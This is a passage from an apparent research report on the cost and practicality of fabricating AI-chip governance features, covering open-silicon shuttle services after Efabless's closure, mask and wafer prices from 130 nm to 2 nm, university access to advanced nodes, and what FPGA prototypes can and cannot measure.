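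TT08 fared best. Designers had submitted their work by early September 2024 and expected chips by April 2025. ChipFoundry, a new company described below, acquired the chips and had them packaged. By 29 September 2025, Tiny Tapeout had received 100 packaged chips and 100 bare dies. By then it considered TT09 unlikely to be finished and had given up on TT10.

Tiny Tapeout then tried other ways to get the same designs made. In April 2025 it put most of the digital ones on an IHP run, using software to generate new layouts with IHP's cells from the RTL that designers had submitted. It could not move analogue circuits this way, because designers draw them by hand for one factory's rules. In June it sent the designs to SkyWater again through a new service run by Cadence, which makes chip design software. That run produced only 40 bare dies for each slot, so Tiny Tapeout could test everyone's design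 but not send everyone a chip. It also gave the affected customers coupons for a later run.

The German research ministry paid for the IHP run, and in return IHP agreed that nobody would sell the chips or send them outside the EU and Switzerland. Halfacree, in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs*, quotes loan terms under which the chips remain IHP's property and are normally lent for two years, after which IHP may ask for them back. Borrowers may not use them commercially and need written permission to lend them to anyone else. Tiny Tapeout promised remote access to designers outside the EU and Switzerland.

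These terms would be awkward for research on verification. A group that wanted to grind a chip open to read its keys would need permission from IHP, which owns the chip. The group also couldn't send the chip to a laboratory in the United States or China. The Stanford shuttle requires all silicon to stay in the United States, so neither scheme could supply the same chip to attackers on both sides of an agreement.

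Within Europe, though, IHP's ownership of the chips makes it easier for other laboratories to test them. IHP ran seven free runs between May 2024 and September 2025, with 670 mm² of space in total. It stores the chips and lends them to the designer "or literally anyone" for up to two years, and asks borrowers to upload their measurements. If a university claimed that its licence checker leaked nothing through its power draw, another laboratory could borrow the same chip and test the claim. Ordinarily, the laboratory would have to ask the university for a chip or pay for its own.

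### Where can designers go now?

Jeff DiCorpo and Mohamed Kassem, both from Efabless, started ChipFoundry to bring back the SkyWater runs. ChipFoundry bought Efabless's assets and planned its first two runs for September and November 2025. According to Tiny Tapeout, a run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half its slots. ChipFoundry decides two months before the final submission deadline and moves the designs to the next run if too few customers have signed up. A doctoral student could therefore finish a layout on schedule and wait months longer for the chip because other people's projects were late. The September run went ahead, and Tiny Tapeout, which used it, expected the chips in February 2026.

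Cadence also sells SkyWater runs. SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon* (2025) lists a price of $10,000 for a design of up to 3.588 by 5.188 mm. The customer receives 40 bare dies and arranges any packaging and testing. Cadence accepted designs for a second run until 16 January 2026, according to Design & Reuse.

Tim Ansell, who started the free runs while he was at Google, now runs wafer.space, which uses GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. CNX Software's *wafer.space lets you design your custom silicon just for $7 per die* (2025) describes its first offer of 1,000 chips for $7,000. Customers may keep their designs secret. The first run closed at the end of November 2025, and wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 1* (2025) records that the wafers spent 12 weeks at GlobalFoundries and arrived in April 2026. Customers on the second run had to buy their slots by 30 June 2026, and wafer.space's *GF180MCU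 Run 2* (2026) schedules delivery for early in the fourth quarter. For the third run, wafer.space has announced a quarter-sized slot from $2,000. A full slot still costs early buyers $7,000, but later buyers will pay $8,000.

IHP plans two paid runs a year for open designs, with 20 bare dies per customer. For the version of the process without bipolar transistors, Herman gives the price per mm² as €150,000 divided by the total area customers book, so it falls from €1,500 at 100 mm² to €1,000 at 150 mm² and stays there for larger totals. There is no price for less than 100 mm², presumably because IHP wouldn't run the wafers. The full process costs about €2,800 per mm² however many people join. *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) gives turnaround times of about six months for the cheaper version and eight for the full one.

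The table compares these offers with chipIgnite in 2021. It uses wafer.space's early-buyer prices and Europractice's academic price, and the IHP figures are for a 2 mm² chip.

| Route | Price | Area | Chips | Price per chip | Price per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efabless chipIgnite (2021) | $9,750 | 10 mm² | 100 | $97.50 | $975 |
| Cadence, SKY130 | $10,000 | 18.6 mm² | 40 | $250 | $537 |
| wafer.space, full slot | $7,000 | 19.7 mm² | 1,000 | $7 | $356 |
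| wafer.space, quarter slot | $2,000 | 4.7 mm² | 1,000 | $2 | $428 |
| Europractice, GF180MCU | €4,980 | 6 mm² | 20 to 50 | €100 to €249 | €830 |
| IHP, without bipolar transistors | €2,000 to €3,000 | 2 mm² | 20 | €100 to €150 | €1,000 to €1,500 |
| IHP, full process | €5,600 | 2 mm² | 20 | €280 | €2,800 |

The areas aren't quite equivalent, because all of Caravel's 10 mm² was available for the customer's circuit, whereas a wafer.space customer also has to fit the ring of connection pads. With the default ring, a full slot leaves 12.9 mm² for the circuit, or about $540 per mm². A quarter slot leaves only 1.7 mm², or about $1,160 per mm². The quarter slot is still the cheapest way in the table to get a small circuit made, and the buyer gets fifty times as many chips as IHP supplies.

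Density also narrows wafer.space's advantage. If GlobalFoundries' process fits half as much logic into a square millimetre as SKY130, a design needs two square millimetres from wafer.space, at $712, to replace one from Cadence at $537. Cadence is cheaper when a group needs a few dozen copies of a large circuit. But attack tests often destroy the chip. A group that ground open 200 chips to see whether its tamper sensor fired would use up $1,400 worth of a full wafer.space slot, or five entire Cadence orders.

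### Does IonQ's purchase of SkyWater change anything?

SkyWater makes all SKY130 chips, whichever company sells the slot. IonQ, a maker of quantum computers, now owns SkyWater. Quantum Computing Report's *IonQ Completes Acquisition of SkyWater Technology Establishing Vertically Integrated Quantum Platform* (2026) dates the completion to 31 July 2026, and Verdict's *IonQ closes SkyWater acquisition* (2026) values the deal at about $1.8 billion.

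IonQ (2026) promises that SkyWater will go on serving "a full range of customers" as a subsidiary under its own name, but does not mention SKY130 or the shared runs. The US Federal Trade Commission's review focused on whether IonQ might limit rival quantum companies' access to the factory, not on SKY130 or the shared runs. Meador (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, thought the risk was small, partly because those companies can protect themselves through contracts or take their work to another foundry.

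That reasoning applies less to users of SKY130. A student who buys one slot through a reseller has no contract with SkyWater and can't use a SKY130 layout at any other factory, but IonQ has little reason to fear a student's usage meter as competition. If the shared runs shrink, the more likely cause is that the factory can earn more from other work. The runs were already infrequent before the sale, with only two submission windows at 130 nm in SkyWater's own 2026 calendar. Its 2027 calendar should be the first real evidence of IonQ's intentions. IonQ can't withdraw the kit, since anyone may keep and share a copy, but without a factory it would be little better than ASAP7 for making chips.

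### What did dependence on Efabless cost?

When Efabless closed, designers lost much less of their design work than of their silicon. The design kit, the free software and the RTL all remained available, and within about two months Tiny Tapeout had most of the digital designs on their way to a different factory. But Tiny Tapeout had bought its manufacturing slots through Efabless, and its customers' finished chips sat unpackaged until another company acquired them.

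The low price had also depended on Efabless. Tiny Tapeout describes the old runs as subsidised and says it would need about 50 times its current volume to get the same price from SkyWater. A university that had planned a series of three chips at the 2024 price would have needed more money for the second, even if the replacement service had started the day after Efabless closed.

Tiny Tapeout has responded by working with all three factories. Besides arranging contracts, it had to rebuild its selector circuit and other shared parts for each process. SwissChips paid for that work at IHP, and two companies, Tillitis and Wit, sponsored it at GlobalFoundries. This protection is reasonable for a service with hundreds of customers, but a research group with one chip and two researchers could seldom afford it. A group that buys through Europractice gets some of the same protection because it can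 choose among many factories.

A group building a governance feature can easily keep its digital circuits portable by writing them in RTL that doesn't rely on one factory's special cells. It could test most of that logic on an FPGA. Parts that need real silicon, such as an analogue sensor that detects a change in supply voltage or a counter stored in SkyWater's non-volatile cells, are harder to move. The group would have to redesign them for another factory and test them again from the beginning. If its security claim rests on those parts, then before submitting, it should ask the reseller who would own the wafers if the reseller closed halfway through the run.

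## What does fabrication cost at the nodes AI accelerators use, and who outside industry gets there?

Open design kits are available only down to 130 nm, while AMD and NVIDIA's current accelerators are made at 2 and 3 nm. Between those nodes, the price of a mask set rises from about $290,000 to roughly $40 million. Universities do get chips made at 16 and 7 nm, on shared runs that the factory controls. Below 7 nm, most groups can only design circuits with kits that no factory will use to make chips.

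### What does the money pay for?

Chip companies rarely publish their costs, so the clearest breakdown comes from a university model. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) prices four accelerators at up to eight nodes, using vendor quotes, interviews with industry experts and the team's own design work. For one of them, a neural-network chip for data centres, it estimates that design and preparation for manufacture cost $8.6 million at 16 nm. This one-off spending is called non-recurring engineering, or NRE. The table splits that sum using the paper's published rates, which reproduce its total to within 0.2 percent.

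| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mask set | $5.70 million | 66% |
| Licensed circuit blocks | $1.05 million | 12% |
| Engineers (about 70 person-months) | $1.02 million | 12% |
| Design software | $0.72 million | 8% |
| Package and circuit board design | $0.14 million | 2% |

The masks account for two-thirds of the cost. The most advanced chips need masks for more than 60 layers, according to *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. At 16 nm, factories also start to split some layers across two masks, because the lines are too close together to print in one exposure. Engineers have to arrange the layout so that it splits cleanly, and Khazraee and colleagues budget twice as much layout labour per logic gate at 16 nm as at 28 nm.

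Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate in *The EDA Primer* that only 20 to 30 percent of the RTL in most modern designs is custom. The rest comes from older designs and licensed blocks. The most expensive licensed blocks are the PHYs, the partly analogue circuits that drive fast signals on and off the chip. In the 16 nm example, one PHY for a high-speed link costs $775,000, most of the licensing bill.

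That price matters for a guarantee processor, which would need fast links to read everything entering and leaving an accelerator. Universities now pay $75,000 for 4 mm² of 16 nm silicon, and the licence for one PHY to put on it costs about ten times as much. A group could leave the PHY out and test its processor over slow links, but that would not show whether the design can keep up with the accelerator's traffic.

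Layout software is also expensive. Khazraee and colleagues budget $20,000 a month for one layout engineer's software and about $13,000 a month for the engineer's pay and benefits. Universities avoid most of the software cost through academic licences.

The plain 2016 package in this model costs $105,000 to design. A current accelerator also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory and an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between the stacks and the processor. Memory makers negotiate the price of the stacks privately. Each stack also needs a controller and a PHY on the processor, which take up area. On Occamy, a 12 nm research chip described below, this interface fills a quarter of each die.

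### Masks and wafers, node by node

Khazraee and colleagues cover nodes only down to 16 nm. For newer nodes, the mask figures come from SemiAnalysis (2022) and from Wong and colleagues. The wafer prices come mostly from trade news sites that quote unnamed suppliers: SemiMedia for 7 and 5 nm, and TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per-wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) for 2 nm. Reported 3 nm prices vary. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites one account of around $20,000 per wafer and another of $25,000 to $27,000. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, describes the 2 nm price as 66 percent higher than the 3 nm price, which implies about $18,000 for a 3 nm wafer.

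| Node | Mask set | Source | Wafer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | Khazraee and colleagues, 2017 | $11,100 | Khazraee and colleagues, 2017 |
| 7 nm | Over $10 million | SemiAnalysis, 2022 | $10,000 | SemiMedia, 2025 |
| 5 nm | Between the 7 and 3 nm figures | SemiAnalysis, 2022 | $16,000 | SemiMedia, 2025 |
| 3 nm | Nearing $40 million | SemiAnalysis, 2022 | $18,000 to $27,000 | Sims and TrendForce, 2025 |
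| 2 nm | Tens of millions | Wong and colleagues, 2026 | $30,000 | TechNode, 2025 |

A 7 nm wafer looks cheaper than a 16 nm one only because the figures come from different years and buyers. SemiMedia notes that the price depends on order size and the customer's relationship with the factory, so a university would pay more than Apple does. AnySilicon, a trade site, reports that TSMC plans to raise base prices at 7 nm and below by a further 5 to 10 percent for 2027.

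### Why do the quoted totals differ so much?

Articles on chip design often put the cost of developing an advanced chip at hundreds of millions of dollars. Wong and colleagues give that range for a new system-on-chip. The total covers much more than masks. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on building accelerators from several dies, also counts validation hardware, licensed blocks, design tools, verification, package design and prototyping, and adapting software to the new chip. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70 percent of a project's effort.

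SemiAnalysis disputed the best-known version of these totals, a chart it attributes to IDC and McKinsey, and wrote that the real cost is "nowhere close" to it. Start-ups that SemiAnalysis had worked with spent $50 million to $75 million on a 7 nm chip, including software, design and tapeout. *Chiplet Cloud* (2023) extends *Moonwalk*'s cost model to 7 nm and estimates about $35 million for an accelerator that runs language models. Such models assume that the design works and that engineers lay out one compute unit and copy it many times. The start-ups' figure is probably the better guide, because it comes from chips that companies built.

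The larger totals are plausible for the newest products. AMD's MI455X contains three kinds of logic die, and each kind needs its own masks. If each set cost $40 million, AMD would have spent $120 million on masks before it could switch on a complete accelerator. Revisions add to that, though each usually replaces only the masks for the critical layers. According to SemiAnalysis, Intel needed six revisions before it could ship its Ice Lake server processor, and by mid-2022 it had reached the twelfth version of the next one, Sapphire Rapids, without finishing.

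Some quoted totals are easily mistaken for design costs. TechNode gives $725 million as the cost of taking TSMC's 2 nm process from research to mass production, while Sims gives the same figure as the cost of building 2 nm factories. Both articles draw on the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Sims's version can't be right, because a leading-edge factory costs billions, and neither version is the cost of designing a chip.

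### The same circuit on a shuttle and on its own masks

A group that wants to fabricate a 2 mm² governance block at 7 nm would pay $62,000 on a shared run, according to Muse Semiconductor's *TSMC University FinFET Program*. The block would fill about 0.23 percent of the largest printable field, 858 mm², so by the cost-sharing formula its share of a $10 million mask set would be $23,000, a little over a third of the price.

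If the group ordered its own masks, it would pay more than $10 million for them and about $10,000 for each wafer. One wafer would yield roughly 30,000 copies of the block, of which the group might test fifty. The total would be more than 160 times the shuttle price, nearly all of it for masks.

Now take an accelerator die at the full 858 mm², made at 3 nm. About 60 fit on a wafer, so at $20,000 to $27,000 a wafer each die costs between $330 and $450 if all of them work. Large dies seldom all work. A common approximation for the fraction of good dies is

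*Y* = e<sup>−*DA*</sup>

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* the die's area. With one defect in every 10 cm², *Y* is 42 percent for the accelerator and 99.8 percent for the 2 mm² block. About 25 good dies per wafer remain, at $800 to $1,080 each. Makers recover many of the others by switching off the faulty cores and selling the chip with fewer.

*Mozart* gives the unit cost as *C*<sub>RE</sub> + *C*<sub>NRE</sub>/*V*, where *C*<sub>RE</sub> is the cost of making one more chip, *C*<sub>NRE</sub> the one-off cost and *V* the number of chips made. A $40 million mask set therefore adds $40 to the cost of each chip for a company that makes a million, but $4 million for a laboratory that makes ten. A company already buying masks for its next accelerator can add a governance block for very little, while a university that wanted to test the same block in a full-size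 accelerator would have to pay for the whole mask set.

Splitting the accelerator into several dies is of limited help at low volumes. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for multi-die chips, includes a four-die system in which three dies are already in mass production and one is new. The new die makes up a quarter of the silicon, but at low volumes its one-off costs dominate the price of the whole system.

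### Which factories let universities in?

TSMC, which makes the accelerators, also runs the main scheme for academic access. Its University FinFET Program is named after a transistor with a raised fin of silicon, which factories adopted at about 16 nm. The program covers 16 and 7 nm. NVIDIA used 7 nm for Ampere, three generations before Rubin. TSMC's *University Program* lists service partners in Asia, Europe, Japan and the United States that handle applications.

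Europractice's *TSMC University FinFET Program* lists the prices in Europe. The table also includes GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, which Europractice sells outside the TSMC program.

| Process | Smallest order | Academic price | Runs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm, small designs | 1 mm² | €16,850 | 2 |
| TSMC 16 nm | 4 mm² | €59,550 | 6 |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm, small designs | 1 mm² | €33,000 | 4 |
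| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 4 mm² | €100,000 | 4 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 2 mm² | €49,050 | 2 |

Through TSMC's programme, the smallest 16 nm order is 1 mm² and costs almost exactly what Europractice charges for 2 mm² at 28 nm. A group that only needs to show that its licence checker works in a FinFET process can therefore do so for about the price of a 28 nm chip. Without the programme, the same 1 mm² costs an academic €26,592. Chips in the newer processes do not take much longer to make. TSMC needs about three months for 16 nm, and Europractice expected chips from the 7 nm run of 7 April 2026 to ship around 6 August.

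These prices are easier to cover with a research grant than with a course budget. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) reports that the 2 by 2 mm minimum some services impose at these nodes costs close to $100,000, and that even universities with strong chip-design programmes rely on industry contacts to pay for teaching tapeouts. Muse now charges $75,000 for the same 4 mm², still far more than a typical course can spend.

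Intel opened a university shuttle in 2022 on its Intel 16 process. At the launch, executives declined to say what it would cost or whether Intel would pay, according to HPCwire (2022). I-Connect007 describes a student tapeout on Intel 16, which uses fewer masks and simpler wiring rules than other processes of its class so that students can learn it in a semester or two. According to the same article, universities will also get access to Intel 18A, Intel's rival to TSMC's 2 nm process. Intel now describes its Foundry Shuttle as open to "select customers and university partners" and publishes no price list for it.

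If that promise holds, 18A would be the first process of its generation that universities could fabricate on. So far, public money for 18A prototypes has gone to companies. RAMP-C, a US defence programme, paid for test chips by NVIDIA and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others*. Intel says the programme helps defence suppliers take designs from prototype to production readiness.

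### What did a university chip at 12 nm take?

Occamy, from ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna, is the best-documented academic chip that comes close to an AI accelerator. It has 432 small processor cores on two identical 73 mm² dies, made in GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, each with a stack of high-bandwidth memory beside it. *Occamy* (2025) reports a peak speed of 768 billion double-precision operations per second.

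GlobalFoundries proposed the project after seeing the group's concept at Hot Chips 2020, an industry conference. The team started on 20 April 2021 and taped out in July 2022 with fewer than 25 people, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026). GlobalFoundries provided the technology, expert advice and the silicon budget. Rambus contributed the memory controller, Micron the memory stacks and Synopsys the design software licences.

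The sponsors haven't published what this was worth, but public prices give a rough idea. One 73 mm² die would cost €1.8 million at Europractice's academic rate for the same process, €25,000 per mm². Twenty-five people for 15 months would cost at most €1.9 million at the €5,000 per person per month used earlier. So the silicon and the people would cost about the same, excluding memory, interposer, licences and software.

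Even with this help, Occamy is small. One die covers less than a tenth of the largest printable area. The link the team designed to join the two dies carries 8 gigabytes per second, whereas Rubin's links to other GPUs carry 3,600. A commercial PHY would have been faster, but it would have tied the design to one factory's process. The group's next designs are Ramora, which also has two dies, and Ogopogo, a 7 nm design with four. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) presents Ogopogo as a concept, with no tapeout.

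TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* recounts that Stanford designed the first chip on TSMC's 16 nm university shuttle and worked closely with the factory on it. Manufacturers chose to help with both this project and Occamy, whose sponsors could expect good publicity and students trained on their products. The same companies might be less generous to a university that wanted to build a working accelerator with a licence lock, because the lock could restrict their customers.

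### Who may see the design kit, and what can they publish?

A university that wants TSMC's 7 nm design kit must apply for access. TSMC treats 7 nm as a leading node, and it reviews each project and approves access case by case (Europractice, 2026). The university then signs a three-way non-disclosure agreement, separate from any it already has for older processes, and each person using the kit signs an acknowledgement before opening a file.

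At 16 nm, the university can install the kit on its ordinary servers if it limits access to authorised people. At 7 nm, it also needs a special room. Muse requires a network isolated from the rest of the university, which researchers can reach only from a campus room with identity checks at the door and cameras and microphones inside. A co-author at another university cannot log in remotely to help with the layout. For a small group, the room may cost more than its first 2 mm² of silicon.

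TSMC offers a third kit, for teaching, which costs $1,000. It contains a complete 16 nm process with cells, memories and tutorials, but TSMC won't make chips from it. Students can practise with realistic FinFET design rules without anyone paying for a tapeout.

The agreements limit publication as they do at older nodes. *Occamy* includes annotated layout images and an area breakdown, and the group publishes the RTL, but the chip also contains Arm's cells and Rambus's memory interface, which the group cannot release. Scheffler and colleagues treat open design kits, open design software and open PHYs as future work.

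A second university would need its own approval from TSMC and its own monitored room to check a published 7 nm figure for a usage meter's overhead. The first group can make checking easier by also publishing a version of the block in an open 130 nm kit, so that anyone can check the logic and the method, though not the 7 nm figures.

### Can researchers design at 2 nm without a factory?

imec, a Belgian research centre for chip technology, publishes what it calls pathfinding kits for 2 nm and for the generation after it, A14. Academics and companies can download the 2 nm kit free, according to imec's *Unlocking tomorrow's technology nodes*. It is part of NanoIC, a pilot line that the European Chips Act supports. Synopsys, which worked with imec on it, contrasts the kit with those of commercial factories, which usually appear only once the process is nearly ready for production and come with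 strict confidentiality terms.

Europractice's *Pathfinding PDK* lists 102 logic cells and 29 memory blocks. The distance between neighbouring gates is 48 nm, and the distance between the closest wires is 22 nm. Multiplying the two gives about 1,060 square nanometres, compared with 1,700 for the 5 nm generation. Unlike any old node, the kit also includes wires on the back of the wafer that deliver power, which leaves more room on the front for signals.

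Like ASAP7, the predictive 7 nm kit, it supports only virtual designs, so it can help with the overhead claim but not the security claim. Its estimates should be more accurate than ASAP7's because imec calibrated its models with silicon measurements. But the rules are imec's own, and TSMC's cells and wires differ from them.

### Do AI-written designs change the cost?

Peddie's *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* describes Redwood Nano, an accelerator from Architect Labs, which says an AI system produced it in under two weeks. The system wrote the RTL, the verification code, the firmware, the drivers and the programs that run on the chip. Redwood Nano runs transformer models on an AMD Versal FPGA. Peddie calls it a prototype and a projection, and Architect Labs has not had it made as a chip.

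If the claim is right, the saving is on engineers and their software, which account for $1.7 million of the $8.6 million in the 16 nm example at the start of this section. An AI system that did all of that work for free would cut the total cost by a fifth. The university would still need $5.7 million for masks and about $1 million for licensed blocks. It would also still have to wait for fabrication, which Wong and colleagues put at three to four months for an advanced chip, and then for testing.

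The saving from automating design work is larger for the biggest and smallest projects. A product whose design costs hundreds of millions, most of it for verification, could become much cheaper to develop. For a small project, a 2 mm² block on a 7 nm shuttle costs €49,050, and two researchers working on it for five months cost about €50,000. An AI system that did most of the researchers' work could nearly halve the total. The group might then be able to afford a second attempt, which first chips often need.

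Architect Labs' claim also has a weakness, which is that the same AI system wrote both the design and the tests. If it misread the specification, it could have made the same mistake in both, and the tests would pass. This matters more for a governance feature than for an ordinary accelerator. Running real models on an FPGA would expose many such errors in an accelerator, because the answers would be wrong. If a usage meter failed to count one kind of operation, the answers would still be right, and its users might never notice. Two states that relied on such a meter would want people, or at least a different system, to write the tests from the specification.

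## What does an FPGA prototype measure, and what does it leave out?

University groups usually test a circuit on an FPGA before they pay for a shuttle run, and many never go further. The group designs the logic under test, but it runs with the FPGA's clock, wiring and memory, which differ from an accelerator's in ways that affect every measurement of speed, size and power.

### How does an FPGA behave like another circuit?

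An FPGA contains a large grid of lookup tables, tiny memories that each store the output of a logic function for every combination of inputs. Suppose a licence checker should let an accelerator run only if the signature is valid, the licence is still in date and nobody has revoked it. These three yes-or-no inputs have eight combinations, so the table stores a 1 for the combination that permits the accelerator to run and a 0 for the other seven. The same table can compute any other function of three inputs if it stores different bits. The FPGA also contains registers, each of which holds one bit from one clock cycle to the next. A usage counter keeps its value in registers and uses lookup tables to work out the next value.

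FPGAs also contain memory blocks and multipliers, which the manufacturer builds as fixed circuits because lookup tables would do the same work less efficiently. Programmable wiring connects all these parts, with a switch wherever two wires can meet. A stored bit opens or closes each switch. Design software translates the RTL into a file, called a bitstream, that fills the lookup tables and sets the switches.

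An FPGA's lookup tables all work at once, like the gates in a finished chip, so an FPGA hardly slows down as a design grows, until the design no longer fits. A software simulator runs on an ordinary processor, which calculates the signals a few at a time, so a design ten times larger takes roughly ten times longer per simulated cycle. *FASED* (Biancolin, Karandikar and colleagues, 2019) reports that prototypes run at tens to hundreds of megahertz, but at hundreds of kilohertz to a few megahertz when one design is spread over several FPGAs that advance in lockstep. Commercial systems can be faster, and Synopsys (2015) advertised up to 100 MHz across several FPGAs.

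Chip companies also use emulators, large machines that can hold a whole chip design and let engineers inspect its internal signals to trace faults. Cadence's Palladium Z3 runs on a processor that Cadence designed for emulation, according to Electronics For You, while Synopsys builds its ZeBu-200 emulator from AMD's VP1902 FPGAs. Cadence advertises a capacity of up to 48 billion gates, and Synopsys (2025) advertises more than 60 billion on its largest machine. Emulators typically run large designs at around a megahertz, much slower than a single FPGA.

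### One second of an accelerator's time

An FPGA running an accelerator's logic at 50 MHz needs 30 seconds to complete the cycles that the accelerator completes in one second at 1.5 GHz. Synopsys quotes Narendra Konda, a vice president at NVIDIA, as reporting 50 MHz on the Synopsys HAPS-200 prototyping system.

*EasyDRAM* (Canpolat, Olgun and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of about 10,000 to a million cycles per second for software simulators. At the slow end, simulating the same second takes almost 42 hours. The table's ranges for software simulators, single FPGAs and FPGA-accelerated simulators (described below) come from *EasyDRAM*, and its range for several FPGAs comes from Biancolin and colleagues.

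| Method | Cycles per second | Time for 1.5 billion cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulator | 10,000 to 1 million | 25 minutes to 42 hours |
| Commercial emulator | Around 1 million | About 25 minutes |
| Prototype on several FPGAs | Hundreds of thousands to a few million | 8 minutes at 3 MHz, 83 minutes at 300 kHz |
| FPGA-accelerated simulator | 4 to 100 million | 15 seconds to 6 minutes |
| Prototype on one FPGA | 50 to 200 million | 7.5 to 30 seconds |

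The simulator figures describe fairly small computer systems. A simulation of every gate in a large GPU would be far slower.

These differences in speed determine which tests a group can run. If an off-switch block needs a new licence every hour, one licence period on a 1.5 GHz chip lasts 5.4 trillion cycles. An FPGA at 50 MHz would run that many cycles in 30 hours, while a simulator at 10,000 cycles per second would need 17 years.

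### How much larger and slower is the same circuit on an FPGA?

*Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) is the classic comparison of FPGAs with ASICs, which are chips made for one purpose. Kuon and Rose implemented each of a set of benchmark circuits twice, once on an Altera Stratix II FPGA and once in a factory's standard cells, both in 90 nm processes. The table shows how many times larger and slower the FPGA versions were on average, and how many times more power they used.

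| | Lookup tables and registers only | With fixed multipliers and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 35 times | 18 times |
| Delay, fastest FPGA parts | 3.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Delay, slowest FPGA parts | 4.6 times | 4.1 times |
| Dynamic power | 14 times | 7.1 times |

Dynamic power is what a circuit uses when its signals change, and static power is what leaks away even when they don't. Kuon and Rose could not settle on a ratio of FPGA to ASIC static power. They estimated 87 under typical conditions and 5.4 under worst-case ones, but did not trust either figure.

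Most of the extra area comes from the programmable wiring. In Kuon and Rose's model of a similar FPGA, lookup tables and registers took up only 3.4 percent of the area of a logic cluster and the routing around it. A custom chip needs little more than that 3.4 percent, which by itself implies an area gap of at least 29 times.

Kuon and Rose's 2007 measurement at 90 nm is old, and the speed gap looks wider when the comparison is with a modern processor. Canpolat and colleagues put FPGA versions of processors at 50 to 200 MHz, one to two orders of magnitude slower than real ones. Much of the difference comes from the kind of chip being compared with the FPGA. Kuon and Rose used standard-cell chips, and they cite earlier work in which full-custom designs, with circuits drawn by hand, ran three to eight times faster than standard-cell ones. Multiplying that gap by the one Kuon and Rose measured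 makes full-custom chips 10 to 37 times faster than FPGAs. Biancolin and colleagues say that some structures in modern processors, such as memories that many units read at once, also map poorly onto FPGAs.

For governance features, the spread matters more than the averages. Among circuits that used only lookup tables and registers, the area gap ranged from 17 to 54 times, so dividing an FPGA's area by the average of 35 could give an estimate between about half and one and a half times the true area on a custom chip.

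Percentages measured on an FPGA can also mislead. Suppose a licence checker would take up 1 percent as much area as a matrix unit on a custom chip. The checker is mostly control logic, so it takes up 35 times as much area on the FPGA. The matrix unit can use the fixed multipliers and memory, so it takes up only 18 times as much, and the checker appears to be 1.9 percent as large as the matrix unit. Kuon and Rose estimated that the area gap would be only 4.7 for a design that filled every fixed block on the Stratix II. If the matrix unit came close to that, the checker's figure would exceed 7 percent. A university that reported this percentage would overstate the relative area of its own feature several times over.

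### How much of an accelerator fits?

Engineers measure an FPGA's capacity in gates, and a simple gate uses four transistors. A GPU with 80 billion transistors, about as many as NVIDIA's Hopper, is therefore equivalent to 20 billion gates. Synopsys rated the largest FPGA in its 2015 system at 26 million gates. The VP1902, which Semicon Leaders Asia's *Synopsys Advances Hardware-Assisted Verification for AI Chip Development* calls AMD's flagship, is several times larger. If it holds 100 million gates, about 0.5 percent of the GPU would fit on it, so the whole GPU would need about 200 of them.

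This is a rough estimate, because many of a GPU's transistors store data, and an FPGA's memory blocks hold data much more efficiently than its lookup tables imitate gates. If half the transistors are memory, the rest make up 10 billion logic gates, about 1 percent of which would fit on the FPGA. Either way, a GPU maker needs an emulator or racks of FPGAs to run the complete design, and a university would have neither that hardware nor the GPU's RTL.

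A governance circuit such as a licence checker with a million transistors has about 250,000 gates and would use a quarter of a percent of the same FPGA. The group can therefore test the whole feature, but has to attach it to a miniature accelerator, often an open-source one. Faults in how the feature would connect to a commercial accelerator may then go unnoticed. If the commercial accelerator has a vector unit and the miniature doesn't, the prototype can't show that a usage meter misses the vector unit's work.

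### Why can a measured slowdown mislead?

FPGA logic runs perhaps thirty times slower than an accelerator's, but the memory chips next to it run at their normal speed. A memory request that takes 100 nanoseconds therefore lasts 150 clock cycles on an accelerator at 1.5 GHz but only five on an FPGA prototype at 50 MHz.

Two governance features would add different kinds of delay to a program that repeatedly computes for 300 cycles and then reads from memory once. A checker that inspects each request adds 30 cycles of logic. A replay guard, which stops an owner from restoring old data, adds a second memory read because it has to fetch a counter.

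| | Accelerator at 1.5 GHz | FPGA at 50 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| No feature | 450 cycles | 305 cycles |
| Checker | 480 cycles (7% slower) | 335 cycles (10% slower) |
| Replay guard | 600 cycles (33% slower) | 310 cycles (2% slower) |

The FPGA prototype slightly overstates the checker's overhead and leaves out nearly all of the replay guard's. A group that relied on the FPGA result would choose the replay guard, which is far worse for the accelerator.

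Canpolat and colleagues measured how much a slow FPGA processor can distort results. They tested RowClone, a technique that copies data inside the memory chips without sending it through the processor. On an FPGA with a 50 MHz processor, RowClone sped up copying and initialisation tests by 306.7 times on average. When they corrected for the slow processor, the speedup fell to 15.0 times. The uncorrected figure was too high because the slow processor delayed ordinary copying but not copying inside the memory.

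An FPGA prototype lacks some parts of the accelerator. An FPGA board usually has ordinary memory modules, and even an FPGA with stacked memory uses its own memory controller instead of the accelerator's. The links between chips are also the FPGA's own. These differences matter for a guarantee processor that has to encrypt or inspect traffic. An encryption engine that handles 16 bytes per cycle processes 0.8 gigabytes per second at 50 MHz and 24 gigabytes per second at 1.5 GHz. Rubin's links to other GPUs carry 3,600 gigabytes per second, so they would need 150 of the faster engines in parallel. A prototype can show that one engine encrypts correctly, but not whether 150 of them can share a link without delaying traffic.

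### How does FireSim correct the timing?

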